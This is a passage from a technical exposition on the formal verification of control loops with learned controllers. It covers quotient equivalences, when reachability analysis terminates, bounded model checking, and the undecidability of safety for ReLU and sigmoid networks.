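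The number of pieces is the main computational burden. A random network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons has 166, and networks with a few hundred neurons can have between 100,000 and 1,000,000 in the input set of interest. Vincent and Schwager analysed a loop for taxiing an aircraft that had about 100,000. They also found that many trained networks are continuous maps with continuous inverses, which made the backward computation for one learned oscillator 16 times faster. But they acknowledge that each backward step scales poorly, so the computation can take a long time even when it needs few rounds.

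### When Reach stops

Theorem 5A of Henzinger and colleagues states that the following three conditions are equivalent for any symbolic transition system:

1. The bounded-reach quotient is finite, so the system belongs to STS5.
2. Reach stops for every observable.
3. The states have a well-quasi-order under which, for every observable p and every number d, the set of states that can reach p within d steps is upward-closed.

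A *quasi-order* is a relation ≤ on states such that x ≤ x for every state x, and x ≤ z whenever x ≤ y and y ≤ z. It is a *well-quasi-order* if every infinite sequence of states contains a state x and a later state y with x ≤ y. The usual order on the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … is a well-quasi-order because a sequence of whole numbers cannot keep decreasing forever. The usual order on the positive real numbers is not, because sequences such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, … can. A set of states is *upward-closed* if, whenever it contains x and x ≤ y, it also contains y.

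The second condition implies the first by counting. If Reach stops after at most i rounds for every observable, the number of steps from a state to an observable is 0, 1, …, i or infinite. There are i + 2 possibilities for each observable, so k observables give at most (i + 2)ᵏ classes.

To show that the first condition implies the third, we place u below v if v can reach every observable at least as quickly as u. The sets in the third condition are upward-closed by definition of this order. Because there are finitely many classes, any infinite sequence of states must visit some class twice. States in the same class are below each other, so the order is a well-quasi-order.

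For the last step, suppose the third condition holds but Reach keeps finding new states for some observable. Pick one new state xᵢ from each round i. Because the order is a well-quasi-order, some xᵢ is below a later xⱼ. Rᵢ contains xᵢ and is upward-closed, so it also contains xⱼ. This contradicts the choice of xⱼ as a new state in round j.

The third condition is useful because one can sometimes establish it before running anything. In the networks of timed processes that Abdulla and Jonsson studied, a larger network can do whatever a smaller one can while its extra processes stay idle, so adding processes never makes the bad state harder to reach. The general theory calls systems with such an order *well-structured*. The obvious order fails for a plant with real-valued states, and in practice one usually runs Reach and waits. The verdict is exact if Reach stops, but one can't tell just from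 its still running whether it will ever stop, and with some controllers it never does.

### Dropping the step count

*Reach equivalence* ignores entry times and merges two states if they can reach the same observables in any number of steps. A set of k observables has 2ᵏ subsets, so this equivalence has at most 2ᵏ classes and is always finite. The three-neuron loop has two classes. One contains U and the interval [0.16, 0.24], whose states can all visit both sides of the boundary, and the other contains the states that never enter U.

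The quotient by reach equivalence also preserves safety, but finding its classes requires knowing which states can reach U, which is the original question. A finite quotient no longer guarantees that the procedure stops, because Reach generates sets that separate states by entry time, and reach equivalence ignores entry times. In a chain where state 1 leads to an unsafe state, state 2 to state 1, state 3 to state 2 and so on, all the numbered states are reach equivalent. But each has a different entry time, so Reach adds one of them per round forever.

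No other procedure can fill the gap in general. Henzinger and colleagues note that an algorithm for computing reach equivalence would decide reachability, which is undecidable for many kinds of symbolic transition system. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that reachability is also undecidable for ReLU controllers, even with the example's plant x' = u and a single initial state. Three state variables and six hidden layers are enough to make it undecidable.

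They also describe a procedure that checks, for k = 0, 1, 2, …, whether an initial state can be in U after exactly k steps. They show that each check is computable for a broad class of plants, including those that switch between finitely many linear maps. If the loop is unsafe, the procedure eventually finds a violation, but if the loop is safe, it runs forever. A finite bounded-reach quotient supplies a stopping rule, because beyond some number of steps no trajectory enters U for the first time.

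### Three meanings of "bounded"

In *bounded-reach equivalence*, the bound d ranges over all numbers, so the comparison has no step limit. If the quotient is finite, there is a number n_U such that every state that can reach U can do so within n_U steps, and the verdict still covers runs of any length.

*Bounded model checking* fixes one number k and looks for a violation within k steps. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005), in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, write the search as a single logical formula:

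I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬p(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬p(sₖ)).

Here I(s₀) means the run starts in an initial state, each T means the system can move from one state to the next, and the last part means at least one state violates the safety condition p. A solver looks for states that make the formula true, and any solution is a run that violates p. If there is no solution, the system is safe for k steps, and the check can start again with a larger k.

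A *time horizon* limits the duration of a run in seconds. In a sampled loop, the number of steps is the horizon divided by the control period. In one benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a rotating weight is meant to steady a cart on a spring. One controller acts once a second and has to keep the state within a box for 20 seconds, or 20 steps. Two others act every half second and have to bring the state into a target region within 5 seconds, or 10 steps. The tool immrax supports only controllers that act continuously, so in its analysis of these benchmarks the horizon does not correspond to any number of control steps.

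Current verifiers often include the time limit in their definition of safety. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines a system as safe if it reaches its goal and avoids the unsafe states during T steps of length δ, a horizon of T·δ. The paper's tool, CLIPPER, joins T copies of the control loop end to end and bounds them together. This gives tighter bounds by tracking how the state at one step depends on earlier ones, but the result still covers only the first T steps.

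Steps and seconds are not interchangeable in hybrid automata. A stay in one mode counts as one step whether it lasts a millisecond or an hour, and several jumps can occur in a row without any time passing. A proof that U is unreachable within three steps therefore does not establish a number of seconds for which the system is safe, or vice versa.

Some definitions limit both jumps and time. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) allows at most k jumps and at most M units of time in each stretch of continuous change. It counts only the jumps as steps. A run with k jumps has k + 1 such stretches, so it can take 2k + 1 steps as Henzinger and colleagues count them.

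Limiting only the duration of runs can make an undecidable reachability question decidable. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that, for automata with rectangular constraints and no negative rates, it is decidable whether a run of total duration at most T can reach a given mode. This holds even for automata that violate the reset rule, without which reachability over unlimited time is undecidable. A run can make any number of jumps in a short time, but *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) proves that if a run of duration at most T connects two states, so does one whose number of steps is at most exponential in the size of the problem, which means the search can stop at a known depth.

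### Completeness thresholds

A deep enough bounded check can also settle whether the system ever enters U. Clarke and colleagues call a number k a *completeness threshold* if finding no violation within k steps implies that there are none at all. When the bounded-reach quotient is finite, n_U is such a threshold, because an initial state that cannot reach U within n_U steps can never reach it. The three-neuron loop has a threshold of 1, so checking a single step from X₀ = [0.3, 0.5] proves that it is permanently safe.

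The existence of a threshold is not very informative, because every system with a given initial set has one. The smallest threshold is 0 if the system is safe and the length of the shortest violation if it is unsafe. Finding the smallest threshold is therefore at least as hard as deciding safety, as Clarke and colleagues point out. n_U is more informative because the same number works for every initial set.

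For finite systems, Clarke and colleagues use upper bounds that depend only on the shape of the transition graph. The *diameter* is the length of the longest shortest path between two reachable states, and the *initialised diameter* counts only paths that start in an initial state. Any reachable unsafe state can be reached within the initialised diameter, so a check to that depth is complete. Other properties can require a greater depth. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues explain in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking* that a violation of a general LTL property consists of a path followed by a loop, and both must fit within the limit.

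*Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) notes that there is no threshold for safety smaller than the diameter if the diameter is all one knows about a system. The only unsafe state might be at the far end of the longest shortest path. A tighter bound must account for which states are unsafe. The *predicated diameter* does this by measuring only the safe part of the graph, starting from the initial states. The bound n_U measures distances to U instead. In the three-neuron loop, n_U is 1 but the diameter is 2, because the run from 0.2 passes through 1.2 before it reaches 0.7.

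Thresholds can be very large because the diameter of a finite system can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Solving the resulting formula can also take time exponential in its size. Clarke and colleagues conclude that bounded model checking is doubly exponential in the worst case, whereas ordinary LTL model checking is only singly exponential. They defend bounded model checking by arguing that its main purpose is to find errors, which often occur early, and that many real systems have small diameters.

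Reach determines n_U only by computing every state that can reach U, and by then the verdict needs just one more intersection. Knowing n_U therefore saves work only if the bound comes from somewhere else. The *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) describes such a case for fault-tolerant algorithms that run on any number of computers, which gives infinitely many systems to check. A program proposes a diameter, uses a solver to check whether it is correct for all of them, and tries another if it is not. For the synchronous algorithms in the literature, the bounds it found were between 1 and 8, and a bounded check to that depth proves safety for every number of computers.

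A similar bound would extend the finite-time proofs for learned controllers to all time. If someone could show that every state of the cart benchmark that can leave its box does so within 20 control periods, a safety proof for the first 20 seconds would also cover all later times. The competition's specification gives the time limit but no such bound.

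## When does the choice between the two equivalences matter?

In the loop with three neurons, bounded-reach equivalence and bisimilarity produced the same three classes. This happened because the loosest of the five equivalences merges exactly the same states as the strictest when a loop has no disturbances, U is absorbing (no run leaves it), and the only question is whether the loop ever enters U. The two can differ if runs leave U, if disturbances give a state several possible runs, or if the requirement is something other than safety.

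### Loops without disturbances

Let f(x) be the only next state of x. To make U absorbing, we replace f by a map f′ that keeps every unsafe state where it is:

f′(x) = f(x) if x is outside U,  f′(x) = x if x is in U.

From any starting point, the two loops follow the same run until they first enter U. They therefore have the same first entry time, and one is safe if and only if the other is.

Suppose the only observables are U and its complement. If two states are bounded-reach equivalent in the modified loop, they can reach U within d steps for the same values of d, so they have the same entry time. Any two states with the same entry time are bisimilar. They are either both in U or both outside it, and each has only one successor. Their successors also have the same entry time, because a positive finite entry time falls by one at each step, while 0 and infinity do not change. The same argument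 therefore applies at every later step.

Conversely, bisimilar states are bounded-reach equivalent in every system. The other three equivalences lie between these two, so all five coincide. Each class consists of all states with the same entry time, which may be 0, 1, 2, … or infinity.

For such a loop, the weaker equivalence has no advantage. Both quotients are finite exactly when the finite entry times have a common bound. Because U is absorbing, repeatedly applying Pre to U gives the same growing sets Rᵢ that Reach computes. Predecessor iteration therefore produces a new set only when Reach finds a new state, and the two procedures stop in the same round.

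Making U absorbing can also turn an infinite quotient into a finite one. The draining tank in the previous section had an infinite quotient only because higher levels take longer to leave U. If U is absorbing, the only two classes are the unsafe levels and the levels that never become unsafe.

The argument holds only if there are no further observables. A run could pass through the initial set X₀ several times, so if X₀ were observable, bisimilarity would depend on every visit, while bounded-reach equivalence would depend only on the first. But X₀ does not need to be observable, since the search can start from every class that contains an initial state.

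### The published theorem

Most of this result is well known in the theory of concurrent processes. Van Glabbeek, in *The Linear Time*, distinguishes fifteen equivalences, with trace equivalence as the coarsest, and proves Park's theorem that they all coincide on deterministic processes. In a deterministic process, each trace belongs to exactly one path, so if two such processes have the same traces, pairing the paths with equal traces matches their entire trees of runs. Vaandrager (1991), in *Determinism → (event structure isomorphism = step sequence equivalence)*, gives a shorter argument for bisimilarity by showing that the relation "has the same traces" is itself a bisimulation.

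The theorem differs slightly from the result proved above. Van Glabbeek observes actions instead of states, and calls a process deterministic if no action can lead from one state to two different ones. To apply this to a closed loop, we can label each step with the observables of the state it leads to. A loop is then deterministic if every state has at most one next state in U and at most one outside U. This definition allows disturbances only if their effect is immediately observable. Vaandrager defends this use of "deterministic" on the grounds that the environment makes the choice and the system's response to each choice is fixed.

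Under this broader definition, trace equivalence still coincides with bisimilarity, but distance equivalence may be coarser. Suppose U is absorbing, and a loop that starts in state s enters U at step 1 or step 3, depending on the disturbance. From state t, it can enter at step 1, 2 or 3. From either state, the loop can be in U at any step from 1 onwards and outside U at any step up to 2. So s and t are distance equivalent, but only t has a run that enters U at step 2.

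All five equivalences coincide only if each state has a single next state. Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer (2024) define determinism this way in *Bisimulation Learning*. They point out that linear-time and branching-time logics without the "next" operator can then express the same properties, because each state has only one trajectory.

Some disturbances, even unobservable ones, make no difference to the choice between trace equivalence and bisimilarity. Van Glabbeek discusses a condition called *determinacy*, introduced by Engelfriet, under which the two equivalences coincide. A closed loop is determinate if any two runs from the same state with the same observables so far also have the same possible observables at the next step. For example, sensor noise may shift the state slightly, but if it never changes which observables can come next, bisimilarity separates no more states than trace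 equivalence does.

### What happens after the first entry

The wheel from the earlier sections has four classes under bounded-reach equivalence, but no two of its positions are bisimilar. If we make U absorbing, both equivalences give the same three classes, one for each entry time 0, 1 and 2. The infinitely many differences between positions therefore all come from what the wheel does after it first enters U.

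The same is true if U is a shorter arc. A position enters U within n steps if it lies in U or in one of the n copies obtained by turning U back by one step, two steps and so on. Because the turn is an irrational fraction of a revolution, the starting points of these copies eventually lie as close together as we like, so U and finitely many copies cover the circle. If U is a tenth of the circle, it takes 16 copies, so the longest wait is 16 steps and bounded-reach equivalence has 17 classes. Without the absorbing step, bisimilarity still merges no positions.

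Whether those later differences matter depends on what U represents. If U represents a collision, only the first entry matters. If U is the part of an orbit where a satellite can contact its ground station, an engineer may care about the whole pattern of visits, which bounded-reach equivalence does not preserve.

### Loops with disturbances

Now suppose U is absorbing and every state has at least one next state, possibly several. Let E(x) be the set of possible entry times from x, including infinity if some run stays outside U forever. The five equivalences depend on progressively more information about these runs.

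Bounded-reach equivalence depends only on the earliest time a run can enter U, while distance equivalence also depends on how long a run can stay outside U. Since no run leaves U, the loop can be in U after exactly n steps if and only if n is at least the earliest entry time. It can be outside U after exactly n steps if and only if some run stays outside for all n steps. Trace equivalence depends on the whole set E(x), because every infinite trace is either safe forever or safe for some number of steps and unsafe from then on.

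Similarity and bisimilarity also depend on when the outcome is settled, so they separate states such as u, v and w (in the section on the five equivalences), even though all three have the same possible entry times, 2 and infinity.

A fuel tank illustrates the difference. The tank holds at most 10 units, an engine burns between 1 and 2 units per period, and U is the empty tank. A level of x can run out after x/2 periods at the earliest and x periods at the latest, both rounded up. Bounded-reach equivalence has six classes: U and the intervals (0, 2], (2, 4], (4, 6], (6, 8] and (8, 10]. Distance equivalence splits each interval in two, giving 11 classes. The stricter equivalences give the same 11 classes. For example, from any level in (4, 5], the next level can lie in (2, 3] or (3, 4] but nowhere else, so any two levels in (4, 5] can match each other's moves.

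The difference can also be infinite. Suppose the tank can be arbitrarily large, and a rupture can empty it in any period. The earliest entry time is then 1 for every tank that still holds fuel, so bounded-reach equivalence has two classes. Distance equivalence has infinitely many, because fuller tanks can last longer if there is no rupture. If ruptures were impossible, the earliest entry times would also be unbounded, and all five quotients would be infinite.

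The additional classes do not help a safety proof. If no disturbance can ever lead from a state to U, the same is true of all its next states. All such states are outside U, so any two can match each other's moves forever, and they form a single class under all five equivalences. The stricter equivalences therefore subdivide only the states from which a violation is possible. An engineer might want these subdivisions to find out how long a failing system could last.

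If a disturbance can take infinitely many values, two states can agree on all finite runs but differ on infinite ones. Suppose the next state from a is any number strictly between 0 and 1, while from b it can also be 0. The number then doubles at every step, and U consists of the numbers from 1 upwards. From either state, the loop can stay outside U for any given number of steps, but only from b can it stay outside forever, by landing on 0. Henzinger and colleagues therefore distinguish trace equivalence from *finite trace equivalence*, which compares only finite runs and would merge a and b. The two equivalences cannot differ in this way if every state has only finitely many next states, because arbitrarily long safe runs then imply one that is safe forever, by König's lemma.

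### Requirements other than safety

Let G be a set of goal states that does not overlap U. The table lists some common requirements for a loop with disturbances. For each one, the second column gives the loosest of the five equivalences that preserves it when no set has been made absorbing.

| Requirement | Equivalence needed | Reduction to reachability |
|---|---|---|
| No run enters U | Bounded-reach | None needed |
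| Some run reaches G and avoids U until then | Trace | Make G and U absorbing |
| Every run reaches G and avoids U until then | Trace | Make G and U absorbing, if there is a deadline |
| Every run returns to G infinitely often | Trace | Only without disturbances, by running Reach twice |
| G can still be reached from every state the loop gets into | Bisimilarity | Treat the states that cannot reach G as unsafe |
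| Some choice of commands avoids U whatever the disturbances | None of the five | None; the question is a game |

### Reaching a goal safely

The states from which some run reaches G without passing through U form the smallest set X with

X = G ∪ (S ∩ Pre(X)),

where S is the complement of U. The formula intersects Pre(X) only with an observable, so trace equivalence preserves the property, as Henzinger and colleagues show for "until" formulas in general.

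Distance equivalence does not preserve whether a state has a run that reaches the goal set G while avoiding the unsafe set U. Suppose state a has two possible runs. One is in U at step 1 and then stays forever in a neutral area outside both U and G. The other is in the neutral area at step 1 and in G from step 2 onwards. State b also has two possible runs. One is in U at step 1 and in G from step 2 onwards, and the other is always in the neutral area. The loop can reach the same observables from both states after each number of steps, so a and b are distance-equivalent. But only a has a run that reaches G without entering U.

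If we make both G and U absorbing, the run from b that enters U can no longer reach G. The goal is then reachable from a but not from b, so even bounded-reach equivalence distinguishes them. This change is valid because the requirement depends only on the run up to its first visit to either set. It would be invalid if the loop also had to avoid U after reaching G.

Without disturbances, bounded-reach equivalence needs no modification. The loop reaches the goal safely exactly when it takes fewer steps to reach G than to reach U, and the equivalence preserves both step counts.

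A controller that faces disturbances normally has to succeed on every run. With both sets absorbing, this means that no run stays outside G forever, since a run that enters U can never reach G. This is not a reachability property, because a run can also fail by staying outside both sets forever. But if the goal has a deadline of T steps, the requirement becomes that no run is outside G after exactly T steps. A program can check this by applying Pre to the complement of G T times, and the check always ends, whether or not any of the quotients is finite. The cart benchmark, which gives two controllers 10 control periods to reach a target region, has a requirement of this kind.

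### Returning and recovering

Some requirements concern the entire future, such as requiring a robot to return to its charging dock infinitely often. Suppose one robot docks at every second step forever, while another docks at step 1 and never again. Both start outside the dock and reach it in one step, so bounded-reach equivalence merges their initial states, although only the first meets the requirement. Making the dock absorbing would not help, because a robot that could never leave the dock could not return to it.

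With disturbances, distance equivalence is too coarse as well. Suppose one robot docks either at every odd step or at every even step, and another docks either at every step from the first onwards or never. If both start outside the dock, their initial states are distance equivalent, but only the first robot is certain to keep returning. Trace equivalence separates them. Henzinger and colleagues express the existence of a run that returns infinitely often as the largest set X such that every state in X can reach a state in

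G ∩ Pre(X).

Here too, the only intersection is with an observable.

Without disturbances, two reachability computations can answer the question. The first finds all the states that can reach G. Let N be the set of remaining states, from which the loop never reaches G. A run returns to G infinitely often if and only if it never enters N, so the second computation runs Reach with N as the unsafe set.

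A finite bounded-reach quotient guarantees that the first computation stops, but not the second. Suppose a robot docks at every second step and uses one spare part on each visit. It may start with any number of parts, and once it runs out, it never docks again. Every state is either at the dock, one step away from it, or in N, so the first computation ends after one round. But a robot with k parts takes about 2k steps to enter N, so the second computation never stops finding new states.

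A related requirement is that the loop can always recover, meaning that it can still reach G from every state it gets into. Without disturbances, this is the same as returning infinitely often. With disturbances, it combines a condition on every run with a condition on some run, and even similarity doesn't preserve it. Suppose a robot can be lost in two ways. In the first, at each step it may find the dock or stay lost. In the second, it stays lost forever. State a leads only to the first situation, and state b can lead to either. The two states simulate each other, because a robot in the first situation can match a permanently lost one by staying lost. But the robot can become permanently lost from b, so only a meets the requirement.

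Bisimilarity separates a and b, but bounded-reach equivalence is also sufficient if we add N, the set of states that cannot reach G, as an observable. The requirement is again that the loop never enters N, which is a safety question. N is already absorbing, because a state that cannot reach G has no next state that can. However, we have to compute N first, and the second run of Reach may not stop.

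### Choosing commands against disturbances

So far the controller has been fixed, so only the disturbances affected which state came next. An engineer might instead ask whether some choice of commands could keep the plant safe, perhaps to build a backup for the network. This is a game between the controller and the disturbances, and an ordinary transition system does not contain enough information to solve it.

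Suppose there are two commands in each of two states, c and d. In c, both commands can lead either to safety or to U, depending on the disturbance. In d, one command always leads to safety and the other always leads to U. If we only list the possible next states, c and d have the same ones and are bisimilar. But only in d can the controller guarantee safety. The predecessor operation therefore has to take account of who chooses:

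CPre(σ) = { x : some command leads from x into σ under every disturbance }.

De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2001), in *Symbolic algorithms for infinite-state games*, extend the classification to such games. They define four increasingly restrictive classes, using game versions of equivalences that range from trace equivalence to bisimilarity. In the broadest class, all games about avoiding or reaching a set can be solved. In the next class, so can games with any ω-regular goal, such as returning to G infinitely often, and the algorithms for this class solve the control problem for rectangular automata. If G and U are both absorbing, reaching G while avoiding U is also a game about reaching G, so it falls within the broadest class.

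Outside these classes, the computation may never finish. *Solving Infinite-State Games via Acceleration* notes that the classical algorithms, which build up the solution step by step, diverge on many infinite-state games. It proposes an acceleration technique to help avoid this.

### Even numbers of steps

A property that a quotient does not preserve may still be decidable. Bounded-reach equivalence does not preserve "some run is unsafe after exactly two steps", but a program can decide this property by applying Pre twice to U. Henzinger and colleagues observe that exact step counts like this one do not prevent termination on STS5.

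Reaching U in an even number of steps is different because it allows infinitely many step counts. It is undecidable on STS5, by the encoding of two-counter machines described earlier. For that proof, Henzinger and colleagues also have to show that the encoding is a symbolic transition system. Its regions are the sets defined by formulas of Presburger arithmetic (whole numbers with addition but no general multiplication). Each instruction changes a counter by at most one or tests whether it is zero, so Pre turns one such formula into another.

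The shortcuts in that encoding give a state several next states, but the property is undecidable even without disturbances. To show this, we can drop the shortcuts and keep the two alternating copies of each non-final configuration. Final configurations have only one copy, which never changes. Let the observable M contain all the second copies and all the final configurations.

Every state can reach M within one step, and every state in M either leaves it at the next step or never does, so bounded-reach equivalence has only finitely many classes. A run from the first copy of the initial configuration is in M at every odd step, but at an even step only if the program has halted. Deciding whether this copy can reach M in an even number of steps would therefore decide whether the program halts. Distance equivalence preserves whether a state can reach M in an even number of steps, so its quotient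 cannot be finite for every program.

If M were absorbing, the difficulty would disappear. A run that reached M after an odd number of steps could stay there for one more, so reaching M in an even number of steps would be the same as reaching it at all. Likewise, if each final state in the original encoding led to itself instead of having no next state, a run that took a shortcut could stay there for one more step, which would make its length even.

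We can also handle the question by adding memory to the loop. We attach a bit that flips at every step, and call a state unsafe if it is in M and the bit indicates an even number of steps. The requirement is then an ordinary safety question about the enlarged loop. But the entry times of the enlarged loop may be unbounded even if those of the original were at most 1, because reaching the new unsafe set can take as long as the program takes to halt.

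A finite bounded-reach quotient can therefore become infinite when we attach a finite memory, whereas a finite trace-equivalence quotient stays finite. Henzinger and colleagues show that if observation refinement generates m regions for a system, it generates at most mk regions for the same system combined with a k-state automaton. This matters for requirements such as "never more than three alarms in a row", which verifiers usually check by attaching an automaton that counts the alarms. For such a requirement, the entry times of the loop and the counter together have to be bounded, not just those of the loop itself.

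## Why do learned controllers often leave no finite quotient?

So far we have assumed that a program can compute Pre exactly. This can fail with a neural network in the loop, because smooth units such as tanh lead to regions that nobody knows how to test for emptiness. Even if every round of Reach is computable, the rounds may never end, and this can happen with a single ReLU neuron.

### Regions that a program can handle

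If the controller is a ReLU network and the plant is piecewise linear, the regions can be finite unions of polyhedra, because Pre maps every such union to another. Linear programming can test whether each polyhedron is empty.

Schilling and Zimmermann use a more expressive description. They write each real number as an infinite string of binary digits and represent a set of states by a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the strings that encode its members. An automaton for a function reads the digits of the input and output side by side. Such an automaton exists for every ReLU network and for every plant that switches between finitely many linear maps. Composing the two gives an automaton for a whole control step. Programs can intersect and complement Büchi automata and test them for emptiness, so the sets they represent can also serve as regions. Some of these sets, such as the natural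 numbers, are not finite unions of polyhedra.

Polynomial plants lead to curved regions. Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, describes ReLU by polynomial conditions, since y = max(0, z) exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. Polynomial equations and inequalities can therefore describe every region for a polynomial plant with a ReLU controller. Tarski's decision procedure for real arithmetic with addition, multiplication and order can then test whether a region is empty, although it requires much more computation than linear programming.

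### Smooth networks and Schanuel's conjecture

The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and tanh do not fit this scheme, because no finite set of polynomial conditions describes them. We could allow regions whose descriptions contain exponentials, and we could still compute Pre by substituting the formula for one control step into the description of a set. But we lack a test for whether such a region is empty. In the 1950s Tarski asked whether real arithmetic remains decidable when the exponential function is added, and the question is still open.

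Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, connected it to neural networks. They asked whether some input from a given set can make a sigmoid network produce an output in another given set. If the weights are rational, this is a statement of real arithmetic with exponentials, and such statements are decidable if *Schanuel's conjecture* is true. The conjecture concerns complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no combination of them with rational coefficients is zero unless all the coefficients are. It states that at least n of the 2n numbers

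z₁, …, zₙ, e^z₁, …, e^zₙ

are algebraically independent, so no non-zero polynomial with rational coefficients relates those n numbers.

Decidability depends on recognising when two expressions are equal, which is difficult when they contain exponentials. Computing enough digits will eventually reveal any difference between their values, but no number of digits can prove that the values are the same. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, every such equality has an algebraic reason, and a program could search for that instead.

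For networks with one hidden layer and inputs from a box, Ivanov and colleagues prove decidability without the conjecture. They rescale the inputs so that the hidden layer's weights are whole numbers, then treat the exponential of each input as a new variable. The exponential of a weighted sum becomes a product of powers of these variables, so only polynomials remain.

Their theorem assumes that the exponentials of the hidden layer's biases (the constants added in each neuron) and of the rescaled limits of the box are rational numbers. By the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, e raised to a non-zero rational power is never rational, so a network with rational biases qualifies only if all these biases are zero. A short argument removes this restriction for rational biases and limits. If they have common denominator m, all their exponentials are integer powers of t = e^(1/m), and Tarski's procedure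 reduces the question to the signs of finitely many polynomials in t with rational coefficients. Since t is transcendental, each polynomial is zero at t only if all its coefficients are zero. Otherwise, computing enough digits of its value determines its sign.

Even so, the result covers only one evaluation of the network. With the plant x' = u, two control steps amount to a network with two hidden layers, because the output of the first evaluation is the input of the second. The theorem can therefore show whether the loop enters U at its first step, but not at its second. If the plant adds the command to the old state, as in x' = x + u, the theorem doesn't cover even the first step, because x then appears both by itself and inside an exponential.

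Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, show that for a richer set of units the connection runs in both directions. Their networks may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, a less common unit that computes ln(1 + max(0, z)). Verifying such networks is decidable if and only if Tarski's question has a positive answer. In the harder direction, they build the logarithm from the units. For 0 < x < 1,

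ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x),

where σ is the sigmoid function. A verification query can run a unit backwards by asking for an input that produces the output x. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so networks of these units can express products, and from products and logarithms Isac and colleagues obtain enough of the exponential function to settle Tarski's question. This direction needs NLReLU, so verifying networks that use only tanh could still turn out to be easier.

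The rapid progress in mathematics in 2026 does not seem to have reached this problem. In October, Kojelis and Lutz (2026), in *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture*, still described the conjecture as unsolved and had to assume it for their main theorem. That same month, OpenAI announced a large set of results produced by an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the results in theoretical computer science and combinatorics and some of those in logic. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but none of the titles concerns Schanuel's conjecture or real arithmetic with exponentials. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes number theory results from the release, but these concern the zeros of L-functions and the distribution of prime numbers.

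A proof of the conjecture would make every round of Reach computable for sigmoid and tanh networks with polynomial plants, but it would not guarantee that Reach terminates.

### A ReLU network that runs a program

For ReLU networks controlling piecewise-linear plants, safety is undecidable even though each round of the control loop is computable. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this by building a network that executes one step of a two-counter machine in each round.

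The machine's program is a numbered list of instructions for its counters, a and b. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it (a counter at zero stays at zero), jump to a given line if a counter is zero, or stop. The state of the loop is x = (p, a, b), where p is the number of the current line. The network outputs the next line number and counter values as u, and the plant x' = u makes u the next state.

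The network has to detect which line is active. For whole numbers p and ℓ, the expression

s = ReLU(1 − ReLU(p − ℓ) − ReLU(ℓ − p))

is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 otherwise. With this switch, a few neurons are enough for each type of instruction. On line ℓ, they could be written as follows:

- Add 1 to a: a' = a + s and p' = p + s.
- Subtract 1 from a: a' = ReLU(a − s) and p' = p + s.
- Jump to line m if a is zero: p' = p + s + (m − ℓ − 1) · ReLU(s − a).

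If s is 0, each formula returns the old values. In the jump formula, ReLU(s − a) is 1 only if the line is active and the counter is zero, in which case p' = m.

A machine with k lines, the last of which is "stop", has k − 1 instructions to simulate. The network evaluates all of them in parallel. The active instruction returns new values and the other k − 2 return the old ones, so the network adds up the results and subtracts the old values k − 2 times. On the last line no instruction is active, so the state stays the same forever.

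Let the loop start at (0, 0, 0), and call a state unsafe if p is the number of the last line. The loop then enters U exactly if the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide this for every machine. All the weights in the construction are whole numbers. Longer programs need wider layers, but never more than six hidden layers.

Schilling and Zimmermann also show that one wide hidden layer is enough. It can compute all six layers side by side and pass each one's output to the next through the state. One step of the original loop then takes seven steps, and a marker that circulates through seven extra variables shows which steps count. In this version, the number of state variables grows with the program.

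These loops cannot all belong to STS5. If they did, Reach would stop on every one of them, and its verdict would decide whether the machine halts. A program with only four lines shows how Reach can fail to stop:

- Line 0: if a is zero, jump to line 3.
- Line 1: subtract 1 from a.
- Line 2: if b is zero, jump to line 0.
- Line 3: stop.

From the state (0, n, 0), this program halts after 3n + 1 steps. The entry times have no common bound, so Reach finds new states forever. But from (0, 0, 0) the program halts after one step, so a particular safety question can be easy even when the quotient is infinite.

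The step-by-step check described earlier eventually finds any violation, so entry into U is *semi-decidable*, meaning that a program can always confirm it when it is true. Safety is not semi-decidable. If it were, we could decide the halting problem by running a program that confirms entry and one that confirms safety in parallel until one of them finished. This also means that some safe ReLU loops have no proof of safety that a program could check. If they all had one, a program could try all possible proofs in turn and confirm safety whenever it held. So whatever kind of proof a verifier uses, with or without Reach, there are safe ReLU loops that it cannot prove safe.

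One might object that the counters can grow without limit, while real machines operate within bounded ranges. But the network can store a counter value n as y = 2⁻ⁿ, which always lies between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the counter then means halving y, subtracting 1 means doubling y up to a maximum of 1, and a counter is zero when y = 1. To halve y only when the line is active, the network can compute

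y' = y − ½ ReLU(y + s − 1),

because ReLU(y + s − 1) is y if s = 1 and 0 if s = 0. Similar formulas work for the other instructions, so reachability remains undecidable in a bounded box.

Korda proves a related result about stability, the property that every run converges to a rest state and that runs starting close to it stay close. It was already known that stability is undecidable for systems that multiply the state by a matrix and then clip each entry to the range from −1 to 1. Since

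clip(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1,

a ReLU controller can reproduce any such system, so stability is undecidable even for linear plants with ReLU controllers. Here too, the state stays in a bounded box after the first step.

### One neuron is enough

Nobody trains a controller to simulate a counter machine, so the proof leaves open whether ordinary controllers cause the same difficulty. A loop with one state variable and one neuron shows that they can. Let

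x' = x/2 + u,  u = w · ReLU(x),  U = {x ≥ 1},

where w is the weight that training has produced. A negative state is halved at every step and never becomes positive, and 0 stays at 0. A positive state is multiplied by w + 1/2.

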